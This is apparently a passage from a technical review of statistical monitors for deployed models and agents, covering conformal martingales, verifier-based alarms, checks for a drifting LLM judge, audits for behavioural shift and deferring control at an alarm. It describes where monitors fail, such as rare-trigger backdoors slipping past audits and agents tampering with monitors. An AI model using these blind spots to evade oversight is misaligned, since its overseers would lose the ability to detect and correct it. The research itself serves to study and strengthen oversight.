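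and no other valid procedure can improve on this to first order. In the example above, with a change after 100,000 observations, the formula gives about 280 observations instead of at least about 100,000. In a simulation with normal data and a simpler version with a fixed score, the median delay was about 350 times shorter than the old method's for the latest changes.

These results assume independent observations and describe changes that come late. After an early change, the new observations soon outnumber the old ones, so each new observation is ranked mostly against other new ones.

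### Keeping the comparison set fixed

An operator can prevent that dilution by ranking every new error against the errors from the same trial grips, but the ranks are then no longer independent. With four trial errors, a new error can land in five places, each with probability 1/5. If the first new error lands above all four, this suggests that the trial errors happened to be small, and the next one lands above all four with probability 1/3. A bet that still pays 5 for this outcome, as if its probability were 1/5, has an expected payoff of 1.67.

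Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, derive the exact odds. With n trial errors, the t-th new error lands in a given place with probability

(1 + number of earlier new errors that landed there) / (n + t).

A monitor that bets at these odds has a test martingale again. With 20 clean images for comparison, this monitor needed 28 observations to detect corrupted images with 80% probability, while the standard conformal martingale needed 176. With 50 clean images, they needed 20 and 40 respectively.

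A small trial sample limits the power of any such test, however long it runs, because even an endless stream that reveals the new distribution exactly adds nothing to what the operator knows about the old one. Kuang and Xia prove that with 20 normally distributed trial errors and a shift of half a standard deviation, no distribution-free test at the 5% level can detect the shift with probability above 72%. With 50 trial errors, the limit is 97%.

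Some monitors reuse a fixed set without this correction. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes one, and therefore reports a false-alarm rate measured on unchanged streams, not a proven bound. WATCH also freezes its comparison set once it begins to adapt, so its bound may not hold from then on.

### A monitor that fired on every stream

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) examines a conformal martingale inside a complete forecasting system. The system predicts five public series: two of transformer oil temperature, and one each of weather, electricity use and road traffic. At every step, one of three large pretrained models forecasts the next 96 values. That model stays frozen, and a small adapter learns to correct its forecasts.

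The adapter is a Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the correction and of that estimate's uncertainty. The greater the uncertainty, the more each new error changes the correction. The monitor's score is the adapter's squared error, scaled by the error the adapter predicts. The monitor ranks this score among the latest 250, splits its wealth across 19 bets, and raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20. Wealth then resets to 1, and the alarm triggers a response meant to help the adapter catch up with a new pattern.

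The researchers ran three versions of the monitored system on every combination of model and series, with three random seeds each and no errors added to the data. All 135 runs raised alarms, between 18 and 1,340 times each. If the scores had been exchangeable and the guarantee had applied, we would expect at most about 7 runs to raise any alarm. The 135 runs replay only five series, so they are not 135 independent pieces of evidence.

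Temperatures and traffic have daily cycles and volatile periods, so the alarms were correct that the scores were not exchangeable. The problem was that the system treated each alarm as a sign of harmful drift.

Han and Qu used two controls to narrow down the cause. They first fed the same monitor independent synthetic scores, without the adapter. It fired in at most 1 of 60 runs in each condition, even over 52,117 steps, so the ranking and betting code did not cause the alarms. They then ran the whole system on synthetic data with a fixed pattern and independent noise. All 60 runs fired, 33 to 42 times each, even though the data did not drift, so the system itself was producing non-exchangeable scores.

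### How the response amplified an error

The weather series contains a short disturbance around step 18,536. During the unsettled stretch before it, the monitor fired every 5 to 10 steps, so its response was almost always active. With TimesFM 2.5, one of the three pretrained models, the squared error at the event reached about 115,500, compared with 9,800 for the same adapter without a monitor. With the other two models, the error grew so large that the experiment's cut-off ended all six runs.

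The response quadruples the adapter's stated uncertainty, multiplies the assumed rate of change by ten (a boost that fades over 50 steps), and fixes the rate at which the adapter forgets old data. Han and Qu tested each of these three parts alone. These are the final average errors on the weather series with TimesFM 2.5.

| Response to an alarm | Final mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.36 |
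| All three parts | 2.57 to 3.06 |
| Uncertainty reset only | 2.50 to 3.03 |
| Boost only | 0.38 |
| Forgetting only | 0.34 |

The reset alone also reproduced all six failures with the other models. This fits how a Kalman filter works, since an adapter that has just quadrupled its uncertainty overreacts to the next extreme error.

The failures also depended on the adapter receiving all 96 outcomes of a forecast before its next update, which is unrealistic because a deployed system would have to wait 96 steps for the last outcome. With that delay, none of the nine weather runs failed, but the monitored adapter still ended with larger errors than the unmonitored one for every model.

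One part of the system, which limited the influence of extreme errors on each update, did greatly reduce the damage from isolated spikes in the data. A fixed cut-off worked at least as well as a version that relied on the martingale, so the benefit did not come from the anytime-valid guarantee.

### Where the dependence came from

Han and Qu's controls did not show which part of the system made the scores non-exchangeable. Two months later, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the system's parts separately in *The Premise Is the Problem*.

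In the drift-free simulation, the monitor fired because the adapter's estimate of the noise in the data was still settling. During that time the average score rose gradually from about 90 to 96, and the monitor detected the trend. With a longer warm-up before monitoring began, it fired in none of the 60 runs. But on the real series, it still fired in all 45 runs when the noise estimate was held fixed.

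Another cause is the overlap between forecasts, as with monthly inflation forecasts that look a year ahead. Here, two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes. To isolate this effect, Han and colleagues simulated a perfectly specified scorer. A textbook conformal martingale reached the threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when every forecast had fresh noise, and in 58 or 59 when the outcomes overlapped and nothing else changed. Using only every 96th score restored the guarantee in this simulation.

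On the real series, feeding the monitor only every 96th score reduced the number of runs with an alarm from 45 of 45 to 11 of 45, or 24%, which is still far more than 5%. Some of these alarms may reflect real changes, since nobody knows whether the series were stable. Part of the remaining dependence is in the data themselves, since the errors of the frozen models, which have no adapter, also set off the textbook martingale in all 45 runs. The experiments don't show how much each source contributes on a real series, and they cover only one adapter design.

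The adapter also made changes harder to detect from its own errors. After the researchers introduced a lasting shift, an e-detector applied to the frozen model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, but it raised none when applied to the adapter's errors. The same effect occurs with the robot whose model adapts to its worn gripper, and in both cases a frozen copy gives the clearer signal.

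### The assumption to check on an agent

An agent adds another source of dependence, because its actions determine which data it sees. Suppose the robot empties a pallet of boxes and then a pallet of bags, and its model correctly predicts success rates of 0.9 and 0.5. The average Brier score is 0.18 on the boxes and 0.50 on the bags. A conformal martingale on these scores can raise an alarm soon after the robot changes pallets, even though every forecast matched the true success rate.

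Using PITs as scores solves this problem when the model is correct, because correct one-step forecasts give independent, uniform PITs however the agent chooses its actions. It does not help if the model predicts 0.7 for both types of parcel. The distribution of the PITs then changes whenever the robot's mix of parcels changes, as with PITMonitor, even though the model's error for each type stays the same.

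Before trusting a monitor that assumes exchangeable scores, an operator should check that the scores would be exchangeable while nothing important changes, even as the agent chooses its own actions, learns, and responds to alarms. That assumption is hard to defend for most agents. If the model outputs probabilities, a test that bets against each forecast, conditional on the history and the action, does not need it.

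If the model gives no probabilities, the operator can at least measure the false-alarm rate. Han and Qu recommend running the deployed monitor on data that contains no change, for as long as it will run in deployment, and publishing the number of alarms. Sixty runs give only a rough estimate, since the true rate could be as high as 4.9% (at 95% confidence) with no alarms and 7.7% with one. The runs also have to include the agent, because Han and Qu's monitor looked sound on synthetic scores and its problem appeared only when they connected the adapter.

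## Tests applied to language-model agents

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, but those tokens are the agent's actions. Their probabilities belong to the policy factor in Cohen and Hutter's product, while monitoring requires the other factor, the probability of the results those actions return. An agent that runs a program or sends a search query rarely states how likely it thinks each result is, so current tests for such agents use substitutes for the missing forecasts.

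| What the monitor records | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| A verifier's scores during one task | The task will end in a correct answer |
| A judge's ratings of the system's outputs | The average rating has not fallen below a healthy level |
| The same judge's ratings of fixed examples | The judge's average gap to human ratings has not changed |
| Behaviour scores of an old and a new model | The two distributions differ by at most a set tolerance |
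| Grades on test cases that an auditor chooses | Every sizeable group of inputs meets a target score |

None of these claims is about whether the agent's predictions are correct. A coding agent may expect its program to pass a test, see it fail, and then repair it. Its prediction was wrong, but its final answer is correct. Another agent may correctly predict the result of every command and still fail because the task is too hard for it.

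### E-valuator

A verifier is a model that scores an agent's work after each step, usually with a number meant as the probability of eventual success. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, a paper first released in December 2025, turn these scores into an alarm. Their null hypothesis concerns one trajectory, the sequence of actions and results on a single task. It holds that the scores follow the distribution found in trajectories that end correctly. The e-process is

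M = (probability of the scores so far in failed trajectories) / (probability of the same scores in successful ones).

M is the likelihood ratio of the whole score sequence under failure versus success, so the scores need not be independent. The two distributions are unknown, so the method estimates the ratio from past trajectories with known outcomes. For each step number, a classifier predicts success from the scores so far, and Bayes' rule converts its output into M. If 60% of past trajectories succeeded and the classifier gives the current one a 30% chance of success, M is (0.7/0.3) × (0.6/0.4) = 3.5.

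An estimated ratio can have an expected value above 1 on successful trajectories, so an alarm threshold of 1/α no longer guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most α. E-valuator instead sets its threshold using a second batch of labelled trajectories. It records the highest M that each successful trajectory reached and sets the threshold so that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of batch, at most a share α of future successful trajectories will cross it. The batch must contain at least log δ / log(1 − α) successful trajectories; with fewer, the method never raises an alarm. For a total false-alarm rate of 5%, E-valuator uses α = 0.045 and δ = 0.005, which requires 116 successes. On the MATH benchmark, a few hundred labelled trajectories were enough for good results, but results with 100 were noisy.

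The false-alarm bound assumes that new trajectories come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and it applies to each task separately. An agent that completes 1,000 tasks correctly can therefore set off about 50 false alarms at the 5% level. E-valuator does not carry evidence over from one task to the next, so it is not a test for a slow decline in the agent.

These methods are still needed when the verifier is well calibrated. In an example from the paper, a verifier correctly gives 99% of trajectories a 0.5% chance of success and the rest a 50% chance. Out of 100,000 trajectories, 995 succeed. An operator who stops every trajectory with a score below 1% stops 495 of those successes, a false-alarm rate of about 50%.

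The experiments covered six benchmarks. The AUC in the table measures how well the verifier separates successes from failures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column shows whether false alarms stayed within the permitted rate under a variant of the 1/α threshold.

| Benchmark | Verifier's AUC | Within the limit at 1/α? |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical questions) | 0.70 | yes |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.69 | no |
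| HotpotQA (questions that need several sources) | 0.65 | no |
| AIME (harder competition problems) | 0.62 | no |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.60 | yes |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.59 | no |

With the threshold set from labelled trajectories, E-valuator kept the false-alarm rate within the limit on all six datasets. On HotpotQA, with a very permissive limit of 40%, it caught 78% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 31%. A similarly calibrated threshold on the raw scores caught only 36% of failures. On MATH, stopping unpromising trajectories early reduced the share of problems solved from 57% to 49% and used 84% of the tokens needed without a monitor.

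*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) found less advantage in the e-process. On MATH problems attempted by a small Mistral model, the 1/α version of E-valuator exceeded its limit at 5% and 10%. A single calibrated threshold on the verifier's score had about the same power as the calibrated version and raised alarms earlier. The timing comparison counts only the failures that each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches slow-developing failures looks later than it is. The conflicting results on power may come from the verifiers, since Schirmer and colleagues used a newer one for MATH. Verifier quality certainly affected power, which fell from above 90% to about 50% at a 30% limit when they replaced the verifier with the Mistral model's own token probabilities.

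Labelled trajectories go out of date when the tasks change. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) avoids the need for them by running one e-process for committing to an answer and another for giving up. The method detects when further reasoning is pointless, but it doesn't test whether the model's predictions are right.

### Has the system changed, or the judge?

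Many companies use a second language model, the judge, to rate their product's outputs, and investigate when the ratings fall. But a provider can change the judge without notice. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a strong effect with a GPT-4o evaluator in May 2026 and none in eight repeats in June, under the same protocol and version label, and attributes the difference to a silent update.

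*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of examples that people rated before monitoring began, to distinguish a worse product from a changed judge. Every few items, the current judge rates an anchor drawn at random. The anchors stay the same even if the product gets worse, so a shift in the gap between the judge's ratings and the human ratings suggests that the judge has changed.

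With all ratings between 0 and 1, the test uses the rescaled gap

g = (judge's rating − human rating + 1) / 2.

If q is the average of g at the start, a bet that the judge has become harsher returns 1 + λ(q − g), where λ depends only on earlier anchors. For example, with q = 0.5 and λ = 1, an anchor that people rated 0.75 and the judge now rates 0.50 has g = 0.375, so the bet returns 1.125. A second bet tests whether the judge has become more lenient. Because the anchors are drawn at random, the bets are fair when the judge hasn't changed, even if the product's own data aren't exchangeable. The test requires an exact q, which a single pass over the anchors provides only if an unchanged judge always gives the same anchor the same rating.

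Another e-process tests whether the judge's ratings of the product have fallen. If the anchor alarm sounds first, or within a set number of items after the product alarm, the verdict is that the judge changed.

Li ran 60 streams of 1,200 items on each of two datasets, one of assistant answers and one of summaries. On unchanged streams, the anchor test had a false-alarm rate of 3% on both datasets, against a limit of 10%. A rolling z-test on the same anchor ratings raised false alarms in 75% of the answer streams and 67% of the summary streams. The z-test compares the recent average with the baseline at the 5% level after every new anchor rating, and this repeated testing raises the false-alarm rate, as Pocock described.

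To test a real change of judge, Li switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash after item 300. The new judge was slightly more lenient on most criteria, by at most 0.072. The test's detection rate for this switch depended heavily on the anchor budget.

| Anchors | Judge rates one at | Detected, answers | Detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | every 20th item | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | every 8th item | 62% | 38% |
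| 200 | every 5th item | 100% | 83% |

After the switch, the smallest budget provides only 45 anchor ratings, compared with 180 for the largest. The number of anchors and their frequency change together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

Too few anchors can also produce the wrong verdict. In a simulation where the judge's ratings dropped by 0.25, the monitor with the smallest anchor budget wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 answer streams and 58 of 60 summary streams. The false ratings set off the product alarm long before the monitor could detect the judge's change from the anchors. With the largest budget, the errors fell to 0 and 5. Waiting longer for the anchors before attributing a drop to the product also helps.

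If the judge and the product both change, the method is designed to return the verdict "judge", so a real decline in the product can stay hidden until someone re-establishes the baseline. The experiments used single answers and summaries, so they do not show how well the method works on an agent's long trajectories.

### Comparing a model with its approved version

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a predecessor of the anchor test, in which an auditor bets on differences between two versions of a model. The auditor sends the same prompts to the approved version and the current one and scores both outputs for some behaviour, such as toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two score distributions is at most ε.

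A neural network trained on earlier prompts assigns each score a value φ between −½ and ½. For a new prompt, the factor is

(1 + φ(approved model's score) − φ(current model's score)) / e^ε.

The distance is the largest average difference in φ that any permitted network can produce. If the distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds e^ε, so the bet is fair.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models by fine-tuning and tested ten versions of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs with up to 2,000 prompts. False alarms stayed below 5%. The test detected a switch to a much better translation model after about 100 prompts.

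A model that was already toxic when the auditor approved it will pass the test as long as it stays equally toxic. The test can also miss a backdoor that only a rare phrase activates, because ordinary prompts seldom trigger it. Finally, the test needs a function that scores the behaviour, and such a function is hard to build for something like deception.

### Audits that choose their next case

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the auditor searches for weak spots instead of using a fixed stream of prompts. The null hypothesis is that the system's average score is at least q on every group of inputs that makes up, say, 5% or more of the total. In each round, the auditor picks a group, draws a case from it at random, and bets that the score will be low. The false-alarm bound holds for any way of picking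 groups and any stopping rule. However, a sound system can fail if the auditor picks the hardest-looking case in the group instead of drawing one at random.

One experiment audited a language-model pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the 83% target, but only 58% of the time in the worst category. Once an auditor has found a group with 60% agreement, the best bet against the target has a growth rate of 0.148 per case and needs about 20 cases to detect the shortfall at α = 0.05. In a separate experiment with a simulated fault, an auditor who knew which group was faulty needed as few as 15 to 25 cases.

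To pass a system, the auditor must reject a different claim, that within a budget of m cases the auditor will settle on groups that all score below q. Zhou and colleagues prove that before case m, no anytime-valid test can reject this claim with probability above α, even if it is false, because the auditor might still find a failing group in the remaining cases. A pass therefore takes at least m cases, although a system can fail sooner. The two claims cannot both be true, so the auditor can test each at level α and keep the overall chance of a false rejection to at most α.

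A pass from a weak auditor is little evidence that a system is sound. In the simulations, auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance often passed systems with a serious fault. A pass certifies the whole system only in the limit of a large budget, and only if the auditor is certain to eventually find a failing group if one exists.

### What a direct test would need

Researchers have begun to collect forecasts of task success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models of the time to estimate the probability that proposed code changes would solve each of 100 programming tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex gave an average probability of 73%, but only 35% of its changes worked. The other two models were also badly overconfident. If every forecast had been 73%, a sequential test using the best bet would have rejected them at α =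 0.05 after about ten tasks.

Training can improve an agent's forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to state its probability of eventual success with every action. In simulated household tasks, the typical gap between its stated probabilities and the observed success rates fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. According to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), tools that retrieve evidence, such as web search, make agents overconfident, so a monitor could bet separately on each kind of tool.

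Forecasts can be well calibrated and still be poor, as in the example of the boxes and bags. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple correction reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01. But the correction only rescales the forecasts, which had barely distinguished successes from failures (AUC 0.58).

Forecasts of tool results would be more like the warehouse robot's forecasts. Before each command, the agent could record the probability that the command will run without an error, and the monitor could bet on each command as it does on each grip. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) compares the next state that an agent imagines with the state that follows, but a monitor can't bet on an imagined state without a probability. An engineer with access to the network's weights could compute the probability the network assigns to the exact text a tool returns. A bet against that probability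 would be valid, but it could easily expose errors about timestamps or file order, which have no bearing on the agent's plans.

A command's result usually arrives at once, while the label for a whole task comes at the end or later. As with overlapping inflation forecasts, a monitor cannot multiply the factors of forecasts that share this one label. It can, however, bet on how the forecasts move. If each is correct given everything the agent has seen, the expected value of the next one equals the present one. A bet that pays

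1 + present forecast − next forecast

is then fair, and it grows if the forecasts tend to fall. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the average forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 37% halfway and 17% at three quarters. If every task followed these averages, wealth would pass 20 during the ninth task, before anyone had checked a single result. (A live monitor would have to use fixed step numbers, since nobody knows during a task when a quarter of it is over.) An agent that said 73% throughout would pass this test, so the final labels remain necessary.

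The monitor also needs a stable definition of a step. In Schirmer and colleagues' framework, a step can be a token, a stage of reasoning or a whole reply. E-valuator has a separate classifier for each step number, so its calibration fails if a software update merges three tool calls into one step. The definition also changes what an average run length means, since 1,000 steps can be 20 tasks of 50 steps or 100 tasks of 10. Hathidara notes that several actions can be right at the same point in a task, which leaves no clear label for whether one step was correct.

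When an agent forecasts the results of its tool calls, each call can count as one step and its result as the label. The software that runs the tools should write the log, because an agent that retries failed calls might record only the last attempt.

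## Harm before the alarm and the case for deferring when it sounds

A worn gripper keeps dropping parcels until somebody notices. The operator cares about how many extra parcels it drops before the alarm sounds.

### From delay to extra failures

Suppose the true success rate is lower by d than the rate p in the robot's model. Each attempt then adds d extra failures on average, so the harm before the alarm is d times the wait. The wait is about log(1/α) divided by the KL divergence, which for small d is approximately d²/(2p(1 − p)). Hence

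extra failures before the alarm ≈ 2p(1 − p) log(1/α) / d.

Since d is in the denominator, smaller errors do more total damage before detection. Halving the error halves the damage per attempt but quadruples the number of attempts. The table uses p = 0.95 and α = 0.05, and assumes the monitor bets on the true rate from the start.

| True success rate | Attempts before the alarm | Extra drops | Extra drops by the formula for small d |
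|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 3,020 | 30 | 28 |
| 0.93 | 796 | 16 | 14 |
| 0.85 | 43 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

These are best cases. If the pads wear out only after a long good period, the CUSUM with a threshold of 1,000 takes about 91 attempts to detect the fall to 0.85, and the robot drops 9 extra parcels in that time instead of 4. If the operator tolerates any rate down to 0.93, a robot at 0.94 can drop one extra parcel in every hundred for years without causing an alarm.

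A similar limit holds for other kinds of harm if each step's harm is between 0 and 1 and depends only on the observed outcome. By Pinsker's inequality, the extra expected harm per step is then at most √(KL/2). Over the whole wait, the total is at most about log(1/α)/√(2 KL), or 8 for the robot at 0.85. Harm that the observations don't reveal has no such limit.

### A single catastrophic failure

An average of four extra failures is too many if one failure is a disaster. Suppose a mobile robot's model gives it a one-in-a-million chance per step of driving off the loading dock, and the true chance is one in a thousand. The monitor bets on the true chance. Every safe step multiplies its wealth by about 0.999, so after 700 safe steps its wealth has fallen to about 0.5. When the robot drives off the dock, wealth rises a thousandfold and the alarm sounds, but the harm has already happened.

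No other valid test would do better if the model is right about everything except the fall. Any record without a fall is less probable under the truth than under the model, and a valid test raises an alarm under the model with probability at most α. The probability of an alarm before the fall is therefore also at most α under the truth. At α = 0.05, the robot falls without warning at least 95% of the time.

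The monitor can warn of a disaster only if something else, such as near misses, goes wrong more often beforehand. Valentin's robot near the cliff understates its position error on every ordinary step, and a monitor can detect that long before the robot reaches the edge. If there is no such sign, protection has to come from a barrier or a rule against driving near the dock.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

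A monitor can bet on an attempt only if it eventually receives the outcome. Suppose customers report broken parcels three days after the grip. At 3,000 parcels a day, the robot makes 9,000 more attempts before the decisive reports arrive. With a success rate of 0.85, the delay adds about 900 extra failures to the original 4.

Prompt labels for a small share of outcomes can be far more useful than late labels for all of them. If inspectors check a random one in ten parcels on the spot, the monitor needs about 430 attempts to collect its 43 outcomes, and the robot drops about 43 extra parcels.

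Late labels can also undermine the false-alarm bound. For independent outcomes, *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that the bound still holds if the delays are unrelated to the outcomes and the monitor processes labels in the order they arrive, fixing its bet before each batch.

Customer complaints violate that condition. If customers report breakages immediately, but the warehouse counts a parcel as a success only after a week without complaints, the first outcomes to arrive are all failures. Each failure triples the monitor's wealth, so the third raises an alarm even though the model is correct. Processing outcomes in the order of the attempts avoids this, but the monitor then has to wait for the slowest label.

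*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes a controller that requests labels for randomly chosen cases and acts on a confidence bound for the loss. When labels are late, the bound stays valid but is wider, so the controller is more cautious until they arrive.

### Testing for harm instead of error

An operator who cares about broken parcels can test for them directly. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that an alarm should not sound for changes that leave performance intact. Their null hypothesis is that the expected loss in deployment is at most the expected loss in trials plus a tolerance ε.

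The method computes an upper bound on the loss from the trial data and a running lower bound from the deployment data. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than ε. For example, if the upper bound on the failure rate from the trial grips is 0.07 and the operator sets ε to 0.05, the alarm sounds once the lower bound passes 0.12. The two bounds share the permitted error probability.

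Podkopaev and Ramdas fed distorted handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Shifting the digits within the image was the only distortion that consistently did enough harm to warrant an alarm, although it looks like the mildest to a human. Fog added to photographs consistently harmed a second system only at the highest intensity.

Some tests that allow for drifting conditions check the average expected loss since deployment began, which reacts slowly to change. If a parcel-handling robot's failure rate rises by ten points after 1,000 attempts, and the tolerance is a five-point rise, the average stays within tolerance for another 1,000 attempts. The robot drops about 100 extra parcels in that time. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) tests the current expected loss instead. Its detection delay still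 grows with the length of the period before the rise, but is shorter for larger violations.

### Doing without most of the labels

These tests need true outcomes. A method that Salim Amoukou and colleagues published in 2024 works without them by replacing the true errors with those predicted by a trained error estimator, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). But a change that breaks the deployed model may also break the estimator. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) object that the guarantees of label-free methods rest on calibration assumptions that are hard to check.

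A few true labels can correct an estimate based on many guessed ones. Suppose a camera flags 12% of the unchecked parcels as damaged. Among the parcels that inspectors also check, the camera flags 11% and the inspectors find 14% damaged. The corrected estimate is 12% + (14% − 11%) = 15%. This estimate is right on average however bad the camera is, and a good camera makes it more precise. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) applies the same idea to betting.

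Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one true label and fifteen guessed ones per step, and a permissive false-alarm limit of 25%. As the images reaching a classifier became noisier, its average loss passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for one that used only the true labels. A label-free monitor raised no alarm during the experiment. When they monitored a language model's answers, the loss passed its limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the one using only true labels did so at about step 530. The guessed labels shortened the delay in both tests, but most of it remained.

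Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, show what can go wrong when a system's own confidence stands in for the outcome. Their monitor watches software that follows one object through a video. The null hypothesis is that the expected tracking quality, between 0 and 1, is at least ε in every frame, and the monitor multiplies its wealth by

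1 + λ(ε − quality).

False alarms stayed within the 10% limit on four video collections when human-drawn boxes around the object were the reference. Average delays ranged from about one to six seconds and were longest for slow-moving objects, whose tracking deteriorates gradually.

In deployment nobody draws the correct boxes, so the monitor has to use the tracker's internal signals. In one video, the tracker lost a sheep but its peak match score stayed high, so wealth based on that score never grew and the monitor using it missed the failure. Two other internal signals dropped several times and eventually gave enough evidence to detect it.

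### A certificate and a robot on a hill

Two papers from October 2026 monitor a quantity that can change before any harm occurs. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) starts from a proof technique in control engineering. A supermartingale certificate is a function of the system's state whose expected value changes in a prescribed way, for instance by falling at least a set amount per step. Engineers can use such a certificate to prove that a robot will reach its target. The proof holds for the model, so the monitor tests whether the expected value also falls as required in deployment.

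Their example is a robot that starts 10 units from its target. At each step it moves 0.01 forward or slips 0.01 back. The model assumes flat ground, where it slips a quarter of the time and gets closer by 0.005 per step on average. The certificate is simply the distance to the target. In the real environment there is a hill between distances 7 and 3, where

slip probability = 1/4 + a × steepness.

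The steepness rises from 0 at distance 7 to 1 at distance 5, then falls back to 0 at distance 3. The monitor converts each step into a score,

score = (change in distance + 0.005) / 0.02,

which is 0.75 for a slip and −0.25 for a forward step. Its wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ × score, with a stake λ between 0 and 1 that it fixes before the step. On flat ground the expected score is 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0, so no stake can profit. On the hill it is a × steepness.

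With a = 0.25, the robot makes no progress on average at the steepest point. A stake of 1 there has a growth rate of ½ log 1.75 + ½ log 0.75 = 0.136, enough to reach a wealth of 20 in about 22 steps. But the slope starts gently, so a monitor given its shape in advance and betting from the foot of the hill would need about 240 steps.

With a = 0.0625, the robot keeps three-quarters of its usual speed even at the steepest point and still reaches the target. It crosses the hill in about 920 steps, and the best possible bets gain a log-wealth of about 3.3 while it does. This is only slightly above the threshold of 3.0, so even an ideal monitor will miss the violation in many runs. In the experiments on the hill, median delays for most monitors were between about 440 and 670 steps.

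Giacobbe and colleagues prove that the probability of an alarm before the certificate first fails is at most α. They also prove a cautious bound on detection. If the expected score is at least ε for N steps and a suitable bet holds a share ρ of the starting money, the monitor detects the failure with probability at least 1 − γ when

N ≥ (8/ε²) log(1/(αργ)).

For ε = 0.1, ρ = 1, γ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, this requires about 4,240 steps. On the hill, the ideal bet against a constant expected score of 0.1 needs about 120 steps on average.

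The monitor sets its stakes by predicting the next score from earlier ones. The table shows how often it raised an alarm in disturbed systems under each of three ways of weighting the earlier scores.

| Systems | Equal weights | Recent scores count more | Scores from nearby states count more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (including the hill) | 62% | 77% | 80% |
| Heating, water tanks, a standard linear controller | 30% | 28% | 84% |
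| Learned controllers with learned certificates | 11% | 11% | 43% |

For example, when a heating system lost 8% of its power, the certificate failed in about a quarter of the steps but held on average over the run. The monitor raised no alarm in 50 runs with equal weights, but with weights that favoured nearby states it raised an alarm in every run, after a median of 3,043 steps. Weak faults were still hard to detect. When the linear controller lost 5% of its feedback, the condition failed at every step, but each version of the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half the runs.

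### Stopping a robot arm at the alarm

The other paper, *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measures how much harm an alarm prevents. It monitors a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and should never rise on average. If these conditions hold, B is a supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality the probability of ever leaving the safe region is at most the starting value of B. The monitor bets that B is rising by multiplying its wealth at each step by 1 + λ × (new B − old B). Keeping λ at or below 1/(old B) prevents negative wealth.

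A learned policy controlled a simulated robot arm in three household tasks. The researchers added six faults, such as rotating the arm's movement commands or pushing its hand, and counted how often the arm left its workspace. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its joints. The researchers tried three alarm thresholds, all based on α = 0.1 and a run of 300 steps.

| Response | Alarm threshold | Limit on false alarms per run | Runs that left the workspace |
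|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | – | – | 46% |
| Patient | falls from about 546 to 10 | 10% | 36% |
| Constant | 10 | 10% | 22% |
| Impatient | rises from about 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 11% |

None of the fault-free runs raised an alarm, even with the impatient threshold. Most of the failures that remained with that threshold happened before the test could accumulate enough evidence. In some tasks, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps.

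### The argument for deferring

These results suggest that the agent should hand control to a person or to a simpler, safer system when the alarm sounds. The argument for this rule has four premises.

1. A correct model rarely sets off an alarm.
2. An alarm has sounded.
3. The error matters for the decision the agent faces.
4. Handing over control is safer than carrying on.

The mathematics of the test supports the first premise, provided that the log is complete, the bets precede the outcomes and the null hypothesis describes a correct model. The monitor that fired on every real series did not meet the last condition. The monitor's record establishes the second premise, if the agent cannot tamper with the monitor.

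Even so, the first two premises do not show that the model is probably wrong, because that also depends on how common wrong models are. Suppose 1% of robots have the fault the monitor bets on. Among 10,000 robots, 100 are faulty, and all of them eventually raise an alarm. Of the 9,900 sound robots, up to 5%, or 495, also raise one. If all 495 do, only 100 of the 595 alarms, about 17%, come from faulty robots. Bayes' rule gives the same figure for a single robot when the monitor's wealth is a likelihood ratio of 20, since the odds of a fault rise from 1:99 to 20:99.

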